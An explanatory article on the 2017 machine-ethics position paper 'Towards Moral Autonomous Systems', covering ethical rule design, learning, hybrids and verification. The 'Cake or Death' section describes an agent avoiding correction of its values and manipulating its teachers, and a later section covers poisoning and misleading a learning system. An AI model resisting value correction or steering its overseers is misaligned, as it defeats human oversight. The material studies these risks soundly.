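# "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" (2017), a paper by Marija Slavkovik and eight coauthors

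## Where the paper came from and what it asks

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* is a 2017 position paper in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave according to the ethical values of the society they operate in. It concerns autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that can, to some extent, operate and make decisions without supervision, such as driverless cars and care robots. Most of the discussion in the field had been about which ethical theory a machine should follow. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) ask how engineers can make a machine do the right thing once people have decided what is right and wrong for it to do, and how anyone else can be sure that the engineers have succeeded.

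The field was still young. According to *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson conceived it as a research programme around the turn of the century, partly to show that a computer can represent ethical values and calculate with them. Both attended the meeting that led to the 2017 paper.

### The seminar and the authors

That meeting was Dagstuhl Seminar 16222, held from 29 May to 3 June 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in rural south-west Germany. According to the seminar's web page, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering Moral Agents*, twenty-six people took part, from fields including robotics, philosophy, law, security and political science. They spent the first part of the week teaching each other the basics of their disciplines, then split into two groups, one on formalising moral reasoning and the other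 on implementing it. In a blog post on the last day, also titled *Engineering Moral Agents*, Winfield (2016) described the central question as how to state ethical rules so that engineers can embed them in a machine, users and regulators can understand them, and someone can verify and certify that they are correct.

The four organisers were Michael Fisher, Christian List, Marija Slavkovik and Alan Winfield. They edited the official record, *Engineering Moral Agents* (2016), and also wrote a short article about the week for the journal *Informatik-Spektrum*. The 2017 paper is a separate text, and all nine of its authors had been at the seminar:

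- Vicky Charisi, then at the University of Twente, studied how children interact with robots.
- Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at Liverpool, worked on verification, which means checking that a system meets its stated requirements.
- Robert Lieck, at Stuttgart, worked on machine learning and robotics.
- Andreas Matthias, at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, and Janina Loh (then Sombetzki), at Vienna, are philosophers.
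- Marija Slavkovik, the corresponding author, is a computer scientist at Bergen who works on collective reasoning.
- Alan Winfield was professor of electronic engineering at the University of the West of England in Bristol and built experimental ethical robots.
- Roman Yampolskiy, at Louisville, is a computer scientist who writes on AI safety and security.

The paper has three versions on the preprint server arXiv, the first from March 2017 and the last from October. By the last version, the authors had changed their classification of ways to build ethical behaviour. No journal version seems to have followed. The computer science bibliography dblp has only the preprint, and the University of Liverpool's list of Slavkovik's papers with Liverpool colleagues includes no published version.

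The seminar's organisers noted that the machine-learning community was "severely under-represented" there. This affects how to read the paper, because its authors knew a great deal about logic, verification and robots but had less knowledge to draw on about systems that learn.

### Why driverless cars made the question pressing

Machines with a little autonomy had been around for decades without anyone needing to give them ethics. In the *Informatik-Spektrum* article *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues attribute this to two old safety strategies. Engineers either kept the machine in a strictly controlled environment, as with automated trains and factory arms, or gave it very little power to change its surroundings, as with a robotic floor cleaner. Neither works for a driverless car, which shares the road with people who have not agreed to any special precautions and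 is heavy and fast enough to kill them. Surgical robots, drones and care robots raise similar problems.

In 2016, the organisers expected many industries to launch autonomous systems within five years. That was about right for cars, since Waymo opened driverless taxi rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020.

By then, public discussion of ethics and driverless cars had come to focus on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side-track, where it will kill one. For a driverless car, the question becomes whom the car should hit. Charisi and colleagues set this question aside because it concerns which action is right, and they study what comes after society has decided that. A manufacturer that had the answer would still have to make the car recognise the situation, apply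 the rule in the time available and convince a regulator that it will do so.

This division of labour is not strict. Some moral theories are much easier to program than others, so what engineers can build has some effect on what it makes sense for society to decide. The authors acknowledge this when they ask philosophers for a theory that a machine can use.

### Motivation from outside

The paper's organising premise is that people and machines have different motives for behaving ethically. The authors argue that people's motive is mainly internal. They behave ethically because they choose to, though incentives, punishments and liability push them in the same direction. A machine's motive is entirely external, because one can always trace it back to the machine's design, and praise or punishment does not reinforce it as it does in a person.

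If the motive comes from outside, somebody has to supply it. "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" names three groups of stakeholders who want the machine to behave ethically. Designers are the developers and engineers who build and maintain the system. Users include its owners, customers and operators. Regulators are government and trade bodies, and the paper also puts insurers in this group. Each group helps decide what the machine should do and needs assurance, in terms it can understand, that the machine does it. Much of the paper is therefore about checking and explaining ethical machines.

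The authors treat the list as provisional, with good reason. They cite a poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which people's answers depended on who owned the robot. Owners and users can evidently want different things, although the paper puts them in one group. Slavkovik later went further in an interview, TekLab's *People know when to break the rules, but machines don’t*, saying that everyone affected by a machine's decisions should have a say in how it behaves. That would add pedestrians, for example, because a self-driving car can affect them even though they did not build or buy it and do not regulate it.

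Matthias had made a related point in his seminar talk. According to the abstract in Lingnan University's *Dagstuhl Seminar 16222*, morality in a machine is a means of making machines interact better with humans, for the benefit of humans. He also warned that people and machines often act together as "hybrid agents", which raises questions about human authority and dignity that researchers will miss if they study only the machine.

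The premise had an optimistic side. We have to guess a person's intentions from their words and deeds, but Fisher, List and colleagues (2016) argued in *Engineering moral agents*, the seminar's opening slides, that we can see how a machine works and, because we build it, can give it exactly the ethical behaviour we want. This is plausible for a program made of explicit rules, but much less so for a system trained on data, because its designers choose the examples and the objective but do not write the resulting rules. The system's motive still comes from outside it, but that no longer guarantees that anyone can identify the motive or correct it.

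### What moral philosophy takes for granted

Engineers who turn to moral philosophy for help find theories about a different kind of agent. Charisi and colleagues identify three assumptions in these theories that don't hold for machines: the agent is human, is fully capable of moral agency, and shares common-sense judgments with everyone else.

The assumption that moral agents are human is so old that philosophers seldom state it. Fisher and colleagues mention work on group agents, such as companies, as an exception. They also note that humans, unlike typical AI systems, are conscious, mortal and emotional, and are raised, trained and motivated by other people. Much moral teaching relies on these facts, for example by appealing to guilt, which is hard to do with a machine that feels none.

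Moral theories usually address a fully capable adult, who can understand reasons, foresee consequences and act accordingly. We make allowances for those who cannot, such as young children. A machine may excel at one of these abilities and almost entirely lack another. A self-driving car, for example, might calculate a braking distance far better than its passenger but have no understanding of why hitting a person is worse than hitting a bin.

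That leaves common sense. A new employee at a bakery knows without being told that killing the customers is not an acceptable alternative to serving them. To show that a machine might need to be told this, "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" uses a thought experiment called "Cake or Death", in which an agent does not know whether it is better to bake someone a cake or to kill them. The name comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, and the problem from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

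### Cake or Death

Armstrong's own point in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) was different and arguably more worrying. An agent that learns its values while it works already has some values when it learns new ones, and the old values can affect its motivation to learn.

The agent in the example assigns a 50 per cent probability to cake being good and 50 per cent to death being good. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which is right without losing any value, and it will then believe the answer. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and that of one cake is only 0.5.

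Should it ask? That depends on which values it uses to judge the outcome.

| What happens | Result | Worth by its present values | Worth by the values it will then have |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks and hears "cake" | One cake | 0.5 | 1 |
| It asks and hears "death" | Three deaths | 1.5 | 3 |
| It does not ask | Three deaths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Since the two answers are equally likely, asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1 by the agent's present values. Not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and kills three people. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. The agent judges its future actions by values it will no longer hold, so it resists learning.

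The repair is to let the probability that a set of values is correct depend on how the world turns out. In Armstrong's notation the agent should choose the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(w | e, a) × Σ u(w) P(C(u) | w)

where the first sum runs over possible worlds *w* and the second over candidate utility functions *u*. P(w | e, a) is the probability of a world given the evidence *e* and the action, u(w) is how good that world is according to *u*, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability that *u* is the correct function in that world. The last column of the table now applies. As Armstrong's earlier forum post *Cake, or death!* works out, asking is worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, which beats 1.5, and the agent asks.

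The problem remains if the agent has worked out in advance that the programmer will say "cake". Asking will then certainly lead to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant still allows three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask. If cakes were easier to make than deaths, it would have a strong incentive to ask, and would even scheme to get the answer confirmed. Armstrong's remedy, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, is to require that no action change the agent's expectation of how likely any set of values is to be correct. The agent may still learn, but it must not be able to predict which way the learning will go, which in effect means that if it knows what it will come to value, it should value that already.

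Even this condition fails for statements that mix fact and value. Suppose the agent can make three of either cake or death and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. Its expected utility is 1.5, because it will find out and make three of the easier one. If a reliable source is about to reveal that the moral option is the harder one, the agent's expected utility drops to 1, so it would prefer not to hear. The condition holds because cake and death are perfectly symmetrical here, yet the agent still avoids the knowledge. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition, requiring it to hold given any fact.

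He also suggests how a capable agent might steer its teachers. It could ask leading questions or wait until people are tired. People also react differently to pulling a lever and to pushing a man in front of a train, so the agent could pose whichever version of the trolley problem gets the answer it prefers.

So the example supports the paper's point about common sense only loosely. Armstrong assumes the doubt between cake and death and asks what an agent with that doubt has reason to do. His result bears more directly on the premise about motivation. If a machine's ethics come from its stakeholders, and it learns them by asking, then a badly designed machine can have a reason to avoid asking or to arrange the answers. These are toy calculations about agents that maximise expected utility, but Armstrong warns that the mistake, though obvious here, is easy to make elsewhere without noticing.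 Slavkovik and Dennis kept the example's name and helped to write a collection of test dilemmas under it.

### What the authors asked of philosophers

After finding that the usual assumptions fail, Charisi and colleagues ask moral philosophers for a scale that shows how much of a moral agent a machine is, rather than only whether it is one. They also ask for a minimal moral theory for machines and for a theory that engineers can implement.

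Researchers have not agreed on the scale that Slavkovik and coauthors requested. In *Perspectives on Moral Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Phillips and colleagues (2023) still wrote that establishing when, how and why robots should count as moral agents was key to progress in their field.

The seminar had more to offer on implementable theories. Fisher and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. A theory that adds up everyone's enjoyment is simple to formalise, but with enough viewers it implies that Jones should be left there. Many people think the size of the audience is irrelevant. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a format that can express either view. It represents a moral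 theory as a function that picks the permissible options from any set of available ones, based on which properties of an option matter in a given context and how bundles of those properties rank. The format can therefore include or exclude "entertains millions" as a relevant property.

A format of this kind doesn't show whether a machine can do the calculation in time. Joseph Halpern stressed at the seminar that a machine has limited information and computing power, and the group found no developed theory of morality for agents with such limits. The group raised the possibility that simple rules might work better for these agents than theories that require them to find the best outcome.

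In the closing discussion, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann gave some support to the idea of a minimal theory. He observed that people do not have a complete moral code either. They agree on clear cases, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering, and argue about the rest. We still regard them as moral agents, so it may be unreasonable to demand more of a machine.

This is hard to reconcile with another claim in the paper, that an algorithm must specify every possible scenario in advance. Taken literally, that claim is false even of many rule-based programs, because a general rule such as "choose the action that harms the fewest people" covers situations that nobody has listed. It is more obviously false of systems that generalise from data. A program trained on labelled images to recognise cancer cells can classify images that were not in its training data. Fisher and colleagues described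 moral training in the same way, saying that a sufficiently rich set of example problems, with the right judgments attached, would be enough to get started. Large language models have since become a familiar example, since they respond to moral questions that no programmer wrote down.

The remaining part of the claim is a worry about unfamiliar cases. Armstrong later worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation", the subject of the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). A system that has learned what a hot dog looks like will eventually encounter a new combination of sausage and bread and have to extend the concept sensibly. "Harm" and "consent" are presumably harder to extend than "hot dog". A designer who uses learning does not have to list the scenarios, but cannot be certain beforehand how the system will treat one very different from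 its examples.

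## Rules, learning and combinations of the two

The designers of an ethical machine can write its rules themselves or let the machine learn them. Charisi and colleagues drew this distinction in two ways in 2017. The March version of their paper used the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up", taken from the ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A top-down designer chooses an ethical theory and works out which actions are right or wrong under it. A bottom-up designer lets the machine learn right from wrong, for example from sample cases or by trial and error. The October version sorted systems by AI method instead. Symbolic methods reason with explicit rules and logic, while "soft" methods are statistics, machine learning and probabilistic reasoning. Top-down roughly corresponds to symbolic and bottom-up to soft, and much of the March text reappears under the new headings with few changes.

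The revision cleared up some confusion. Engineers usually use "top-down" to mean splitting a task into smaller tasks, and the authors had used the term in both that sense and the ethical one. They had also introduced the two terms in the wrong order, so "top-down" seemed to mean giving a machine moral agency, which the rest of the March text attributes to bottom-up systems. The new terms also make it clearer how easily a system can be checked, because engineers have well-developed techniques for analysing explicit rules and far fewer for analysing a trained network.

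We can't tell where a system's ethics came from just by knowing its AI method. People may have written its standards or the machine may have learned them, and either way the result could be a readable rule or a mass of numbers. "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" cites three systems that show why it helps to keep these questions separate.

### A ranked list of principles

In the main symbolic example, from *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), a program uses an ethical policy to choose the least unethical plan available. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates an ethical policy as a pair ⟨E, ≥⟩, where E is a finite set of principles, such as "do not harm people", and ≥ ranks them by how bad it is to violate each one. The ranking must cover every principle but can include ties.

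The same four researchers had worked out the method for an uncrewed aircraft in an earlier paper. In normal flight the aircraft follows plans that already comply with the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan isn't working, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might violate, and the program then compares the labels.

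One of the scenarios in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, is a brake failure on the runway. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. Violations are ranked, with a higher rank for a graver violation.

| Plan | What it puts at risk (rank) | Gravest rank |
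|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

To compare two plans, the program ignores the violations they share and compares the gravest remaining violation of each. Turning left and turning right both endanger the aircraft itself, which leaves the lights (2) against a person (3), so turning left is better. Turning left is also better than going straight on (2 against 4), so the aircraft turns left. It does so even though turning left violates two principles and going straight on violates only one, because the number of violations matters only when the gravest ones are equal.

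When the aircraft is low on fuel, the cancelling step determines where it lands. Landing on an empty road violates principles of ranks 4 and 2, and landing in a field with power lines violates those two and also principles of ranks 3 and 1. Landing in a field full of people is worse than either because it violates a principle of rank 5. The aircraft therefore lands on the road.

This differs from the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for military robots, which checks each proposed action against the rules and forbids any that breaks one. A system that could only forbid actions would not help an aircraft without brakes, since all three of its plans break a rule.

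The method is easy to follow because it leaves a lot out. Dennis and colleagues record whether a plan violates a principle but not how badly, so hitting one person counts the same as hitting ten. The labels also omit probabilities, so a slight risk to the manned aircraft outweighs the certain loss of the uncrewed one. The method also makes the large assumption that plans come already labelled with the principles they violate. In the prototype the researchers wrote the labels by hand for each scenario, but a real aircraft would have to work out for itself that the shape on its right was a person. Dennis and Slavkovik later noted in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that most of the field relies on this assumption and seldom states it.

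### A rule learned from cases

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) begin with an ethicist's judgments about particular cases. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, gives each action a whole-number score for every ethically relevant feature, and says which action is better. The program then searches for a general rule that fits these judgments. It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules rather than numerical weights.

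In one of their driving cases, a person is in front of the car, and the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake. Should the car take control? The two actions differ on two features:

| | Respect for the driver's autonomy | Prevention of imminent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Take control | −1 | +1 |
| Leave the driver in control | +1 | −1 |
| Difference | −2 | +2 |

The ethicist says that the car should take control, so GenEth stores the differences (−2, +2) as a correct preference and their reverse (+2, −2) as an incorrect one. It starts with a rule that accepts both, requiring only that each difference be at least −2. It then raises these minimums until the rule rejects the incorrect preference but still accepts the correct one. Raising the minimum for autonomy would exclude the correct preference, so GenEth raises the minimum for harm to −1.

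A rule based on this case alone would be far too permissive. It would also approve of taking control from a driver who is safely steering round an object, where the ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone (+2 for autonomy, 0 for harm). If we add that case and keep to these two features, the same procedure gives a rule with two clauses. One action is preferable to another if

Δharm prevention ≥ 1, or (Δharm prevention ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

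where Δ is the difference between the two actions' scores. Roughly, the car should prevent harm where it can and otherwise respect the driver's wishes. From all six of the Andersons' driving cases, with five features, GenEth produced a rule with five clauses. One is the harm clause above, and another is the second clause with extra conditions about lanes and speed limits.

The program also detects when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. The ethicist must then either name a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. GenEth therefore works bottom-up but produces a rule that a person can read. Charisi and colleagues discuss the Andersons' work under soft methods in October, although the learned rule is as explicit as the aircraft's ranked list.

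Charisi and colleagues doubt that a learning system avoids the need to choose a moral theory. Somebody has to configure which features of its data it uses, and in their view, choosing to record the consequences of an action but not the agent's motive is already to some extent a choice of theory.

GenEth partly supports them. The program has no built-in list of features, so ethicists can add any they think matter. But it always represents an action as a set of duties satisfied or violated to some degree. Dennis and Slavkovik point out that this explicitly adopts the theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties and no master principle for ranking them. When a driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, we might say that the driver's reason for speeding makes the difference, but GenEth records it as harm prevented.

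The argument is strongest about the features a designer leaves out, since a rule learned from data that contain nothing about motives cannot depend on motives. It is weaker about the features the designer includes, because the same features are compatible with very different moral views. An ethicist who thought that drivers should always keep control could use the Andersons' features, give the opposite verdict about the person in the road, and get a different rule. Moral assumptions therefore enter through the verdicts as well as the features.

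Developers of large language models don't choose features by hand, and the training text discusses motives as well as consequences. Developers still make moral choices when they select that text and decide which answers to reward, but these choices are harder to find afterwards.

### A robot with two people to rescue

Engineers may also choose an ethical theory because it is easier to implement. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield, who had already built a robot that judges actions by their results, observes that such a robot is much easier to build than one that follows duties or has virtues, because it can estimate consequences by simulation.

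Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used small wheeled robots in a 220 by 180 centimetre arena with a "virtual hole", a marked square that counted as a dangerous drop. One robot, A, had the hole's position and a simulator that modelled A and the other robots. A second robot, H, stood in for a human and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect. Twice a second, A's software simulated about thirty possible actions ten seconds ahead and estimated the danger of each to A and H.

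The researchers explain the ethical rule with a simplified example in which danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or bears left, it is safe (0) but the human falls into the hole (10). If it drives straight on, both fall in. If it bears right, it bumps into the human at low speed, which is a danger of 4 to each but keeps the human out of the hole. When the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule has the robot take an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise the robot takes the action least dangerous to the human, which in this example is bearing right.

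With one H in danger, A headed it off every time. The team then added a second, at the same distance from the hole. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) reports the results of 33 runs:

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In the runs where A saved neither robot, it clearly had time to save one. Winfield found from the videos that A would start towards one, detect the danger to the other and turn round, until it was too late to save either. The successes depended on chance, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes put one robot in danger slightly earlier. The team had given A no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule and partly to see what would happen in a balanced dilemma.

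Charisi and colleagues cite the experiment when they warn that designers who build in a single moral theory assume it will never leave the machine in a dilemma. (They also say that the robot implements Asimov's three laws of robotics, but Winfield and colleagues compare its rule only with the first, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm.) The robot seems to have failed less because of its moral theory than because it did not commit to one rescue. If it had picked one at random and kept to that choice, it would probably have saved at least one of the other robots in most runs. The experiment is a good example of the main concern of "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems", since a society could agree that either rescue was acceptable and still build a machine that completes neither.

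The robot is also hard to classify, because people wrote its ethical rule but its decisions come mostly from simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) describe a later design of this kind and contrast it with approaches that rely on verifying logical statements.

### What each approach makes difficult

The great advantage of written rules is that people can agree on them before anyone uses the machine, and check them. For example, the program listing that Dennis and colleagues printed for the brake-failure example gives the four ranks in the reverse of the order in their text. Under the paper's own rule, those numbers would send the aircraft straight on towards the manned aircraft. A careful reader can find this mistake in four lines of code, but could not if the ranking were spread across the weights of a neural network.

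But rules may have unexpected results even when people can read them. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that refused to evacuate people from a fire at night. Its designers had used the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology which permits some harmful side effects but forbids using a harm as the means to a good end. They gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. The total was +9, but people needed the lights to find their way out, so the reasoner treated the electricity use as a harmful means to their safety and ruled out the evacuation. The team had missed this when they wrote the example, and at first could not agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate result of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the escape.

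"Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" lists several other difficulties with rules. General principles are abstract, so someone must decide what each term means in practice and how continuous sensor readings become statements such as "there is a person ahead". Principles can also conflict, and choosing between them means settling old philosophical disputes for a single product, though the authors thought governments might take the lead. They mention a German plan under which cars would damage property rather than injure people and would never classify people by characteristics such as age.

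In March they had also complained that rule-based systems lack common sense. By October they had made this objection more precise. Designers must write common sense into a symbolic system explicitly. Reasoning with these facts is a bigger obstacle than storing them, because the more a formal language can express, the more computation it takes to work out what follows from a set of statements, or even whether the statements are consistent.

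Learning avoids much of this work and may cope better with situations that the designers did not foresee. However, a learned system usually solves a problem without guaranteeing that it will do so again or showing why it chose a particular solution. "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" concludes that soft methods are likely to be unsuitable for critical systems. It adds that the problem arises even if only low-level parts of a machine use learning. A perfectly verified ethical policy is little help, for instance, if a learned vision system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. The paper also states that most real systems would use learning at that level, for example in computer vision. Together, these statements would rule out most of the machines the paper is about.

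The judgment was wrong as a prediction about use, since driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads and depend on machine learning to recognise what is around them. It has held up better on assurance. Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2024 that formally verifying purely bottom-up systems might still be beyond current abilities, which leaves less rigorous methods such as testing.

### Combining them

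Since the two approaches have different weaknesses, the authors suggested three ways to combine them:

- **By principle.** Decisions that might cause a death follow a fixed policy, while the machine learns from its owner how to handle matters of autonomy.
- **By context.** The machine normally uses what it has learned, but must use written rules in certain predetermined situations.
- **By stage.** The machine learns to recognise the ethical implications of its actions, then applies a written theory to them.

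Dividing decisions by principle requires a rule about which part of the system is in charge when one decision involves both principles, as when a patient refuses a medicine that would save their life. Dividing them by context requires the machine to recognise the context, probably with a learned component. Working in stages addresses the gap in the aircraft example most directly, because learning would supply the labels and the ranked policy would choose. However, the policy would not correct mistakes in the labels.

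In 2017 the authors knew of no implemented hybrid. The designers of one system called it a hybrid, but the authors could not see how it differed from a bottom-up system. GenEth arguably came close, since it learns from examples and produces an explicit rule, but it does both with a single symbolic technique.

Researchers have since classified the field in other ways. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) compares systems by features such as how they represent an ethical principle. In one of these systems, the principle is a hidden measure of value that the machine has to discover through reinforcement learning (trial and reward). *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) distinguishes machines with a separate ethical component that constrains everything else from machines that treat every decision as an ethical one.

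By 2024 Dennis and Fisher were calling hybrids an emergent field. A typical design learns some of the information an ethical theory needs, such as how good or bad each outcome is, and then applies the theory top-down. Dennis and Fisher also imagine a machine that learns its users' values, stores them as explicit rules, and regularly rechecks itself against standard scenarios in case those users have taught it something unacceptable. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a similar idea, with formal ethical checks throughout an AI system's development and an adjustable priority order for resolving conflicts.

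The most widely used combination of written principles and learning was not foreseen in the 2017 paper. The AI company Anthropic trains its language models partly using a document that it calls a constitution. In the original method, from 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles, and the developers trained it on the improved versions. A model then judged pairs of answers by such principles, and the developers used its choices in further training. Anyone can read the principles, as with a symbolic system. But the finished model doesn't work through a ranked list as the aircraft does. What it has learned from the principles is in its weights, so readers can tell from the document what the developers intended, but not whether they succeeded.

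### Manipulation and misuse

A machine that learns its behaviour from people can learn the wrong things from them. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversation, on 23 March 2016 and took it offline 16 hours later because users with no need for technical knowledge had taught it to make offensive statements. Charisi and colleagues warned that someone could corrupt a learning system more slowly, by feeding it carefully crafted cases that lead it to bad conclusions. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

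Manipulation can also be accidental. The authors imagine children who discover that driverless cars slow down near them and make a game of it. The delays annoy the passengers, and eventually someone disables the safeguard. The car has learned nothing and its rule is a good one, so limiting a machine to written rules does not protect it from manipulation.

Some people will build harmful systems on purpose. The authors list armies, governments, companies seeking a monopoly, criminals, doomsday cults, and AI safety researchers who want to secure their funding by creating a problem to solve as possible culprits, but they don't estimate how likely any of these is. Winfield's robot illustrates their worry. To protect a person, it has to predict which action will hurt them least, and a programmer could change one line of the rule to make it choose the action that will hurt them most.

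The last concern in "Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" is "cultural imperialism", the possibility that the values of the society that supplies a machine will shape its behaviour and, through it, the ethics of the society that uses it. This could happen without bad intentions, because companies sell the same product in many countries, and behaviour that is ethical in one region may be unethical in another. GenEth's rules depend on which ethicists judge the cases, and a language model's behaviour depends partly on who writes its principles. Letting each machine learn from local users would reduce the problem, but it would also give those users the kind of influence that Tay's users had.

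## Specifying, checking and explaining ethical behaviour

However engineers build ethical behaviour into a machine, they have to convince other people that it works. We already expect similar evidence when a tool or a person could hurt us. The maker of a chainsaw has to show that it is safe within stated limits, and a surgeon has to pass examinations. Charisi and colleagues propose adapting the steps that software engineers follow for ordinary programs. Engineers specify what the system should do and verify that it does it. They then validate the system by checking that this behaviour is what its users and regulators want. Finally, a recognised body certifies that the system meets a standard.

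### Stating what the machine should do

Even specifying ethical behaviour is difficult, because nobody has a ready list of requirements. Regulators can set general ones, designers can add stricter ones, and owners may have their own preferences, such as how much privacy they want from a care robot. One of the few official sources in 2017 was the British standard BS 8611, which sets out the ethical issues that a robot's designers should consider but leaves the designers to resolve them.

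"Towards Moral Autonomous Systems" suggests three forms that an ethical requirement could take. The first is a formal or legal rule, for example that a car must drive at walking pace within ten metres of a child. The second is a set of example scenarios, each paired with the right choice, like the cases that ethicists supply to GenEth. The third is a "statistical envelope", a range of acceptable results over a large and possibly random set of test cases. For example, a regulator might require a car to keep at least a metre away from pedestrians in 99.9 per cent of simulated journeys.

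Each form leaves something undecided. With a rule, someone has to define "child" in a way the car's software can use. Scenarios are easy for non-programmers to write and discuss, but they don't settle the cases in between. An envelope allows some failures, so someone has to decide how many, and the overall figure could be good even if most of the failures involve people in wheelchairs.

### What a model checker can prove

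Model checking is the most rigorous way to check a formal rule. Engineers supply a requirement written in formal logic and a model of the system that specifies everything it could do. The checker explores every possible execution and either confirms that the requirement holds in all of them or returns one that breaks it, which helps the engineers find the mistake. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a version that examines the executions of the actual program instead of a separate model, so a mismatch between the two can't affect the result.

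Dennis and colleagues used model checking on their uncrewed aircraft, whose program picks the least unethical plan. For the low-fuel landing, they considered an empty field as well as the road and the two dangerous fields. They checked all fifteen combinations of these four sites, few enough to work through by hand. Dennis and Fisher report that the check showed that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

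An earlier paper by Dennis and colleagues has a harder case, in which timing matters. Another aircraft is approaching head-on. The uncrewed aircraft has turned right, as the rules of the air require, but the other aircraft is still coming towards it. Every remaining plan violates something:

| Plan | What it violates or puts at risk (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | Other aircraft (4) |
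| Emergency landing | 500-feet rule (2), objects on the ground (3), other aircraft (4) |

The checker let the other aircraft appear or vanish at any moment and let each manoeuvre succeed or fail. The team checked four requirements of the form

always (the chosen plan violates φ → every untried plan violates something in L)

where φ is a principle and L lists φ and others at least as grave. All four held. Each check took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

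A program that tried the emergency landing first would fail, because turning left breaks only the turn-right rule. If the aircraft has already turned left without success, the policy ranks returning to base above the emergency landing, since both plans risk hitting the other aircraft and the emergency landing has two more violations. A program that chose the emergency landing at this point would still meet all four requirements, because returning to base also violates the gravest principle. The four requirements therefore don't establish that the program always picks the most ethical plan, though Dennis and colleagues noted that further requirements of the same kind could.

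The requirements are also about what the program believes. The 2016 paper concludes that the program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof covers that choice, but not the cameras, the labels or the brakes. If the planner labels a field as empty when people are having a picnic there, the aircraft can land on them without breaking any requirement in the proof.

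Checking that a program follows its policy does not show that the policy's ranking is right. The program listing for the brake-failure example, which has its four ranks in reverse order, would pass this check because the program would follow the reversed policy. It would fail a check that the aircraft never heads for a manned aircraft when it can turn left. Dennis and Fisher use both kinds of check and compare them to verification and validation. They argue that engineers need such checks even when stakeholders have approved every rule. Many people would have approved the rules of the smart home that did not evacuate people at night, but checking whether it always evacuates them in a fire exposes the mistake.

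*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* objects that the method assumes a single context, which the designers have foreseen. Dennis and colleagues had conceded much of this. Their contexts are phases of flight, such as taxiing and landing, and the aircraft is in only one phase at a time. If two contexts with different policies overlapped, the program might have to choose between two principles that neither policy compares.

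### Tests instead of proofs

Testing can cover the whole machine, including its sensors, but only in situations that someone tries. How many trials are enough? Suppose the machine fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is 5 per cent or less, a clean run gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below p. Solving for n gives

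n ≈ 3/p

Showing that the machine's failure rate is below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below one in a million requires about three million. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the machine will work, because 3,000 drives down the same sunny street would show very little about how it drives in snow.

Charisi and colleagues call aircraft autopilot software the "gold standard" of safety and ask whether AI systems need to inspire at least as much confidence. Aviation regulators generally want a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, so manufacturers also rely on backup systems and on analysis of the design.

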